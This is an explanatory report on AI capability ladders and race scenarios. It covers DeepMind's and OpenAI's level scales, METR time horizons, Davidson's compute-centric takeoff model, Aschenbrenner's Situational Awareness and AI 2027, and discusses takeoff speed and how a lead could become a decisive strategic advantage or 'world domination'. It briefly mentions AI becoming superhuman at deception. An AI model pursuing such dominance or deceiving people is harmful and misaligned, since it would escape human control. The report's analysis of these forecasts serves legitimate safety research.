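# Capability ladders in AI race scenarios: from early chatbots to strategically decisive systems

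## What a capability ladder is and why race scenarios use one

A capability ladder is an ordered set of levels of AI ability, each with a stated condition for reaching it. The levels range from chatbots that answer one prompt at a time to systems that could give their owner power over every rival. The engineering body SAE International grades self-driving cars in a similar way, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). AI researchers have borrowed this format for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. AI companies put similar levels into their safety policies, and economists use them to put dates on changes in what software can do at work.

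Capability ladders matter most in race scenarios, which are stories, games and models in which companies or states compete to reach higher levels of AI first. A prominent one, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain that stays a few months ahead of its competitors. Anyone writing such a scenario has to decide who is ahead, by how much, and what being ahead allows. A ladder makes it fairly easy to show who is ahead, but the size of the lead is harder to specify, and most ladders leave it open.

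### Four ways to define a level

One approach compares the system with people. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, define "Competent AGI" as performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that a system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023 the team placed ChatGPT one level lower, because it met the standard for short essays and simple code but not for most other tasks. They did not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, so there is no test for whether a system has reached the level.

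Task length is a more measurable condition. The evaluation organisation METR reports a time horizon for each leading model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task duration, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. A four-hour horizon at the 50% rate means that the AI has even odds of completing a job that would take an expert four hours, not that the AI itself works for four hours.

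To get the number, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR first times people on a set of tasks. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the fall. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 4^(1/b). With b equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of only one hour, so a claim about a horizon means little without its success rate.

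A time horizon also means little unless the kind of task is specified. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, but that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision is poor. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark figures, and that the gap is growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

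A level can also depend on how much of AI research the AI does itself. The superhuman coder, the first big milestone of *AI 2027*, does the coding while people decide what to study. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define it as an AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Such levels matter in a race because an AI that does AI research shortens the time to the next level. An evaluator can also test how much an AI speeds up research, without measuring what share of the work it does. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it asked whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate AI research at the company.

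The remaining approach is based on the balance of power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats any AI that could provide such an advantage as a plausible target of a race, whether or not it counts as AGI. This report calls such a system strategically decisive.

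Unlike a score against human percentiles, strategic decisiveness depends on rivals' capabilities as well as the system's own. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, states, "Advantage is necessarily relative." The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have let someone rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An unchanged system could be decisive in March but not in June because a rival had caught up.

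### Order without distance

Most ladders are ordinal, meaning that they rank levels without measuring the distance between them, just as a marathon's finishing order doesn't show whether a second or an hour separated two runners. Percentiles can hide this because they look like distances. The step from the 50th to the 90th percentile of skilled adults covers 40 points and the step from the 90th to the 99th covers nine, but we can't infer from this which step takes AI developers longer. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between their levels may be nonlinear, and that an AI that learns to pick up new skills might reach the next level sooner.

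Estimating the time between milestones is much harder than agreeing on their order. Lifland and Jurkovic start from an AI that has mastered RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and define a series of milestones leading to the superhuman coder, each strictly harder than the one before. They and two professional forecasters use this same ordered list to estimate the months between consecutive milestones at the 2024 rate of progress. One milestone requires the AI to work without ready-made tests and with only a vague description of the project. Jurkovic's median for that step is 3 months, Lifland's is 6, and the aggregate of the two professional forecasters is 18.3. Lifland's own 80% interval runs from under a month to nearly four years.

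Time horizons are measured in hours, which are real units, but someone still has to judge which horizon corresponds to which level. Lifland and Jurkovic, who wrote the forecast together, differ by a factor of 80 on the horizon a superhuman coder needs on METR's kind of tasks. Lifland's central estimate is 10 years of human work, and Jurkovic's is a month and a half.

A race scenario needs the time between levels as well as their order, because its plot depends on how many months one competitor is ahead of another. Suppose the front runner has a six-month lead. If levels arrive two years apart, the two competitors are on the same level three quarters of the time, but if levels arrive two months apart, the front runner is three levels ahead. For many other purposes the order is enough. A regulator, for example, can attach a duty to a level without knowing when anyone will reach it.

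The spacing matters most during takeoff, when AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks in one year. *AI 2027* considers it plausible that this could happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A front runner with a six-month lead would finish takeoff before its rival started in the fast case, but would be only a tenth of the way through when its rival started in the slow case.

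*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could dominate even in a soft takeoff, where growth is gradual, continuous and spread over many projects. People often assume this is impossible. Kokotajlo supposes a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claims that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years would give the same advantage as 30 years did then. If it were 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or under four months, would be enough. He puts the chance that one project gets into such a position at 30% or more.

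The conversion depends on a historical premise, which Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, supports mainly with examples of warships, aircraft and colonial conquest. It also requires a lead that survives leaks and spying. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes that there must be a point of capacity at which one AI becomes dominant. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a position in between in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but short of that he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. So people on both sides of this argument need to know how fast AI moves through the levels.

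### Measuring the pace

Scenario writers often start with effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. According to *AI 2027*, training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25, about 67 times as many. If better algorithms had also made each operation three times as effective (a number chosen for illustration), effective compute would have grown about 200 times. Effective compute measures how far apart two models are, but it has no direct link to ability. A 200-fold increase does not by itself show whether the new model can run an experiment.

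AI then speeds up the development of better AI, creating a feedback loop. Two measures of this speedup are easy to confuse. Uplift is how many times faster people do a kind of work, such as coding, with AI help than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI progress as a whole becomes with AI help. Uplift is nearly always the larger number.

Suppose coding is half of the work in AI research, and AI makes it 10 times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 0.5 for everything else and 0.05 for the coding:

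1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

When coding is half the work of research, making it ten times faster makes the research about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the research would be only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

AI progress as a whole speeds up by even less, because the "AI R&D progress multiplier" in *AI 2027* covers only algorithms. The multiplier already accounts for the time needed to run experiments, so a value of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.25. By the same calculation,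 the 1.8 above becomes 1.4.

Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the loss is larger. In their example, AI agents make researchers 50% more productive, but algorithmic progress speeds up by only 15% because the researchers still have to wait for scarce computing power.

The multiplier also measures speed relative to human research, and a large one may not last. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year under human research, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. But if physical limits allow only five to ten more halvings, as in the original example, the cost would stop falling within weeks.

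By November 2026, there was a real estimate to compare with the fictional ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Because some of it probably had other causes, the doubled pace does not imply a progress multiplier of exactly two.

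### The levels that recur

The published ladders use different names and conditions, but much the same handful of levels keeps turning up:

- Pre-frontier chatbot: answers prompts, cannot act on its own, and is weaker than the best models of its day.
- Coding assistant: writes pieces of code on request, for a programmer to check and fit together.
- Multi-step agent: takes a goal, uses tools such as a web browser, and carries out a chain of actions to reach it.
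- Autonomous researcher: plans experiments, runs them and interprets the results with little human help.
- Superhuman coder: does the coding in AI research far faster, and in far greater numbers, than a company's engineers.
- Superintelligence: is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The lower part of this list already has dates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026), a study of American employment, dates the start of wide use at work to March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering), and January 2026 for agents.

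The order is disputed. *AI 2027* has the superhuman coder arrive before AI can do the whole of a researcher's job, which reverses the fourth and fifth entries. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) places "Self-Improving AI" below "Baby AGI", though many readers would expect self-improvement near the top. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. A developer can give the same model, with the same tools, more or less freedom to act without its user, so on this view an agent need not be more capable than an assistant.

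AI capabilities are hard to put in a single order because a system's skills can be uneven. OpenBrain's Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but does badly at video games it hasn't played before. A system like that can fail an easier condition on a ladder while meeting a harder one. Morris and colleagues point out that the order in which skills develop also has practical consequences, since an AI that became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

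## Levels defined by skill and autonomy: Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2023–2024

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to handle uneven skill by grading AI systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. They gave each system one of six performance levels and classed it as either narrow (built for one task or a clearly limited set) or general (able to do a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills).

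| Level | Condition | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
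| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

Stockfish is at Level 5 in the column for narrow systems, while ChatGPT is at Level 1 in the column for general ones. Stockfish beats every human player but can only play chess. ChatGPT can attempt almost any written task, but in 2023 its weaknesses included mathematics and factual accuracy.

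The comparison with skilled adults starts only at Level 2. Most adults can't program at all, so an AI could write better code than 90% of adults and still fall short of Level 2 for programming.

The team drew six principles for a good scale from nine earlier definitions of AGI:

- It should cover what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system need not be conscious or think like a person.
- It should combine generality with performance.
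- It should cover mental tasks, including learning and knowing when to ask for help, but not require physical ones.
- It should depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
- The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if those are harder to score.
- It should mark levels along the way instead of a single finish line.

The fourth principle matters in a race because an unreleased model counts the same as one on sale. It conflicts somewhat with the fifth, though. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users can't write the prompts that produce its best pictures. So the level depends on whether we grade a model's best output or the output an ordinary user gets.

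A tester can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached the level is harder, because nobody can list every mental task. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be a very high share of the test tasks but probably not 100%, since people fail some tasks too.

### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues use a second scale, also from 0 to 5, to grade how independently a system works. At Level 0 people do everything. At Level 1 AI is a tool for small sub-tasks, such as checking grammar. At Level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At Level 3 human and AI collaborate as equals. At Level 4 the AI leads and the person gives guidance, and at Level 5 the AI is a fully autonomous agent.

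More skill makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. The Google DeepMind team expected equal collaboration to become likely with Competent AGI, AI-led work with Expert AGI, and full autonomy (Level 5) only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Level 5 implies a system that behaves as intended without continuous oversight and consults a person when necessary. Companies have since sold "agents" without any agreement that AI is even Competent. It is doubtful that these products meet the Level 5 standard, so their sale is weak evidence against the team's expectations.

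The two scales together are meant to help judge risk. Morris and colleagues associate Expert AGI with job losses, and most of the extreme risks with the two levels above it. They note that the first nation to reach superintelligence might gain a substantial military advantage. They also suggest linking their levels to the safety thresholds that AI companies had begun to publish.

### OpenAI's five stages

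OpenAI put skill and autonomy on a single scale. According to PYMNTS, the company showed it to employees on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of the internal document:

- Level 1, Chatbots: "AI with conversational language"
- Level 2, Reasoners: "human-level problem-solving"
- Level 3, Agents: "systems that can take actions"
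- Level 4, Innovators: "AI that can aid in invention"
- Level 5, Organizations: "AI that can do the work of an organization"

According to Quartz's summary of Bloomberg's account, a Reasoner can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no access to tools, and an Agent can act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI placed itself at Level 1 and close to Level 2, and its leaders showed employees a research project in which they believed GPT-4 displayed human-like reasoning. On 23 July the company called the levels "a work in progress" in a post on X, which Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) reproduces.

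Each of these definitions is only a phrase or a sentence, with no test, pass mark or success rate. It isn't clear whether an Agent's "several days" are days of running time or days of human work. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that it also isn't clear where AGI belongs. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match that definition to Exceptional AGI, Level 4 on their scale. On OpenAI's scale, AGI could come before or after Level 4, but probably not after Level 5, since doing the work of an organization is already more than any one person can do.

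The order of the levels is also questionable. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists, surely counts as "AI that can aid in invention", but it can't hold a conversation. It therefore meets the literal condition for Level 4 but not the one for Level 1. OpenAI presumably had general-purpose models in mind, and those did reach the first three stages in order. Dominski and colleagues date the first widely available chatbot to November 2022, the first reasoning model to September 2024 and the first agent to May 2025, which leaves gaps of 22 and 8 months. If we instead use the dates when each kind of AI came into wide use at work, the second gap is 12 months, so the apparent acceleration depends partly on what counts as arrival.

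### Using stages to study jobs

Dominski and colleagues wanted to find out whether employment changed more in the occupations where AI's abilities had grown most. They needed only a rough set of stages for this, and used four: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They had a language model split 19,281 tasks from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, into 99,157 subtasks. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask at every stage.

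The score for a task, from 0 to 100, is

E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

where A is the percentage of the task's time that AI could save, B is the share of the task AI could complete without a person, and C is the share on which people keep an advantage, for example because the work requires physical presence or legal authority. Suppose AI could save 60% of the time on a task and complete 40% of it alone, and people keep the advantage on 30%. The score is then (60 + 40 + 70) / 3, or about 57.

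The average across occupations rose from about 12 before chatbots to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. These averages measure the distance between stages, which most ladders don't do. On this measure, chatbots were the biggest step, at 15 points, and the next two were 9 points each.

I would not read much into the exact distances, because the models rated written descriptions of each stage instead of testing real systems.

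The OpenAI model gave agents the lowest scores of the three and the Claude model gave them the highest, so the size of the last step depends on which model does the rating. But all three models ranked the occupations in a very similar order. The rise in an occupation's score from the first stage to the last correlates at 0.71 with how many of its workers report using generative AI.

The study compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023. Occupations whose scores rose more did not lose employment overall, relative to occupations with similar workforces. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each additional 12 points that an occupation's score rose. Most of the decline was among young people without a college degree, in office and customer service jobs, and programmers contributed little to it. Unemployment among these young workers did not rise, which suggests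 that employers hired fewer of them rather than laying them off. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these changes. They found no such pattern from 2017 to 2022, which counts in favour of AI as the explanation. But controlling for how common remote work is in each occupation, and for how that changed, reduces the decline by up to half.

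### Why one grade misleads

A single grade for a whole system can change sharply with the share of tasks the system must pass, which Morris and colleagues left open. Scoring each task separately avoids this problem. Suppose a test covers ten kinds of task, and one AI is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on six of them and at the 20th on the other four. If a level requires 60% of the tasks, this AI is Exceptional. If it requires 70%, the AI drops three levels to Emerging. A second AI at the 55th percentile on every task is Competent under both rules, so it ranks below the first AI under the 60% rule and above it under the 70% rule.

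One response is to score many abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI.

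| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

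GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", hide such gaps in products. A model that can't remember last week's work can reread all of it each time, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten abilities equally in the total, because a system can collect points for speed while being unable to retain anything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They say an AI could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to about 44%.

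*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, so strength in mathematics can't make up for weak memory. A system's score in each family is its worst result on any test set in that family. But applied to the ten scores above, this rule would hide the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by giving them the same grade, since both have a zero.

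In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own reply, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the single grade with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the AI and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks, then plot where the AI falls among the people on each faculty.

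The sample would represent adults with at least a high-school education, so its percentiles would differ from those of Morris and colleagues. Beating the median high-school graduate at a specialised task is much easier than beating the median specialist. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers mostly hire specialists, so comparison with specialists seems more useful for questions about work. Burnell and colleagues do not offer their profiles as a substitute for testing a system on the job it will do.

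So far the framework is a plan. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and there are few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced that Google was launching a public competition to build the missing tests.

The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a workaround that hides poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would grade the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledge that if an AI can look up historical events, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory. At a minimum, they require that the human participants have the same tools.

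In a race, a system's capability profile can matter more than whether it is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some strategically important systems could come before or after AGI, including AI that can attack power grids and AI that can do all of AI research by itself. A company could have one of these systems even if the system's total score is still well below 100%.

### Grading GPT-6 Astra

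OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how much a grade can depend on judgment. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry and a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Huang for never defining the term and Marcus for adopting stricter requirements than those in the definition he had helped write.

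OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra was also tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. These test how an AI copes with novelty and ambiguity, and how it plans and adapts, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

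On the DeepMind scale, Astra's mathematics is plausibly Exceptional, though neither result is given as a percentile of skilled adults. Its overall level is probably 1 (Emerging) or 2 (Competent). The argument for Emerging is that generality includes learning new skills, and Astra, on the standard harness, did not solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which people can. The argument for Competent is that people will use Astra with OpenAI's software, which nearly closes this gap with people. Competent seems the better fit because Level 1 is for systems only somewhat better than an unskilled person, but two tests can't establish performance on "most" mental tasks. Todd observes that even the 2025 update of the DeepMind paper keeps AI at Emerging, but that passage still refers to the chatbots of September 2023, so it doesn't settle Astra's level.

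On OpenAI's scale, Astra comfortably passes Level 2, since research mathematics is harder than basic problem-solving. Whether it reaches Level 3 depends on what "several days" means. That month, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but this supports Level 3 only if days of human work count and the AI may work under human direction. Whether Astra reaches Level 4 depends on the wording used. It very likely qualifies if the standard is to "aid in invention", which an AI can do by helping a scientist test an idea. The stricter wording requires an AI to come up with its own innovations, and a high score on problems whose answers mathematicians already know doesn't show that Astra can do this.

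## Levels placed by computing power: Davidson's takeoff model and Situational Awareness

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's scales don't give dates, but a forecaster can estimate them by assuming that AI reaches a level once effective compute passes some amount. If a level needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the level is three years away. Forecasters have fairly good data on the growth rate, but they mostly guess the amount each level needs.

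### Measuring effective compute

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" means the quality of the training algorithms. If it doubles, each arithmetic operation achieves as much as two did before. Forecasters usually count the total in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a 100-fold increase is two orders of magnitude and a threefold increase is about half of one. The unit also needs a base year, because algorithms improve. Davidson counts in operations with 2020 algorithms, and one operation with 2025 algorithms might equal ten of those.

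Researchers measure software progress by tracking how much computation a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. RAND, an American research organisation, reports that this amount halved about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, a gain of roughly threefold each year.

However, the gain depends on which standard we fix. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose ladder is described below, estimates that the cost of getting half the answers right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell about 1,000-fold in under two years. That is the cost of running a model, not training one, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but it shows that progress on a particular skill can differ greatly from a single growth rate.

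Davidson's framework assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. This rules out the possibility that a new algorithm could achieve something that no amount of computation could have achieved before.

### Davidson's model: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He asks how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and includes the mental part of physical jobs. He counts a task as one AI can "readily" automate if doing so would be profitable, firms could do it within a year by making it a priority, and there are enough chips to run all the copies needed. He estimates that AI at the 20% level could add about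 $10 trillion a year to world output.

His best guess is that the 20% level takes 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms and the 100% level takes 10^36, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The evidence for this is weak, as he says himself:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude.
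- People with 10% bigger brains score about 5 IQ points higher. If this held far outside the human range, a brain ten times bigger would gain about 120 points, which he thinks is enough to cross the gap. That suggests only one or two orders of magnitude.
- Some tasks may require AI to train on problems that take a month of thought instead of a few seconds. In that case the gap is more than five.

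He considers anything from one to eight plausible.

Davidson then estimates how long AI developers will take to cross the gap. With human investment alone, he expects effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about eight years. Growth is faster at first, because a company can use a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, but that share can't keep rising. A more detailed simulation, which includes more of the factors that slow research, gives about 12 years.

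But AI will do part of the work itself. Suppose AI automates a share x of all tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining ones. If AI at least keeps up on its own tasks, output rises by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − x)

Automating half of all tasks doubles output. AI can also do much more of its own tasks than people did, which raises output further until the human tasks become the bottleneck. On Davidson's best guess about that bottleneck, the total gain is at most the cube of the initial twofold gain, or eightfold. At 75% automation, the gain is between fourfold and 64-fold.

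The same formula applies to research on chips and algorithms, so automation speeds up the growth of effective compute, which allows more automation. Automation also grows the economy, which leaves more money for training. In the model, investment rises sharply once AI can automate 6% of tasks. Scarce computing power for experiments limits this feedback, but it still shortens the crossing from about 12 years to 5.

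With Davidson's best guess for every input, the model gives a result of five years. Across many runs with different inputs, the median is about three years, partly because the gap must be small in the cases where AGI is easy to build. The middle 80% of the runs range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. His personal estimate, which allows for things the model leaves out, also has a median of three years, with a range of 0.3 to 20. He expects superintelligence less than a year after the 100% level. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but you still wouldn't want to try it.

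The model's median date for AGI is 2043. This depends on a deliberately cautious assumption that software currently doubles every two and a half years, whereas RAND's figure is eight months. Davidson says a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

The model can't predict when AI will gain many of the abilities that matter most in a conflict, which is a bigger problem for race scenarios. It can predict when AI could automate 30% of research, but not when AI will be superhuman at persuasion or deception. The model still clearly influenced later scenarios. Kokotajlo, who went on to write *AI 2027*, wrote most of the description of the framework in Davidson's forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Davidson also thanks Lifland and Aschenbrenner for feedback.

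### Aschenbrenner's ladder: from preschooler to AI researcher

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, one of its safety researchers, in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which Aschenbrenner (2024) predicts AGI by 2027. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares each OpenAI model with a student:

| Level | Model | Operations in training | What it could do |
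|---|---|---|---|
| Preschooler | GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10^21 | Write a few plausible sentences |
| Elementary schooler | GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | Do simple tasks after a few examples |
| Smart high schooler | GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 | Write and debug complex code, pass school exams |
| AI researcher or engineer | Expected by the end of 2027 | 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's | Work alone for weeks on a project |

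Situational Awareness measures the step from preschooler (GPT-2) to smart high schooler (GPT-4) in orders of magnitude. GPT-4 used 2,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, or 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude, which the essay rounds to 3.5 to 4. It then adds one to two for better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

For the four years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner expects effective compute to grow by another two to three orders of magnitude from bigger clusters of chips and one to three from better algorithms. His best guess for the total is five, or a factor of 100,000. As an illustration, he supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train. A company with 100,000 times the effective compute could then train an equally good model in about a minute. Effective compute grew by about as much between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so he expects a similar jump in ability.

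The best guess of five orders of magnitude is a little high. Aschenbrenner's trends add half an order of magnitude a year from computation and half from algorithms, for a total of four in four years. Getting to five requires assuming the biggest cluster he considers plausible, or starting the count in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training.

He also expects large gains from what he calls "unhobbling", removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Developers can let it reason step by step, give it tools, or let it take in more text at once. On a set of tasks from METR, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the released version scored 20%, and a version with better training and tools scored nearly 40%.

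In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner emphasizes longer thinking more than any other gain. In 2024 a model could usefully produce a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal months. He guesses from experiments with the board game Hex that this increase of four orders of magnitude in thinking might be worth three orders of magnitude of training compute.

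Davidson and Aschenbrenner expect very different capabilities from the same amount of effective compute. If better algorithms made each of GPT-4's operations as useful as 10 to 100 operations with older algorithms, another five orders of magnitude would bring the total to between 10^31 and 4 × 10^32. With that much effective compute, Davidson expects AI to automate around 20% of cognitive tasks, while Aschenbrenner expects it to do nearly all jobs that people could do remotely. Much of the difference may be unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner leaves out of the total but Davidson would count as better software. Adding three orders of magnitude for longer thinking, one form of unhobbling, brings the total close to Davidson's 10^36. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 therefore depends heavily on unhobbling, which he finds the hardest part of the progress to measure.

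### Turning the ladder into a race

Aschenbrenner thinks millions of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A short lead would then matter much more, as in Kokotajlo's argument about soft takeoff.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter, he argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be militarily decisive. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of months might be enough if takeoff is fast, but others dispute this.

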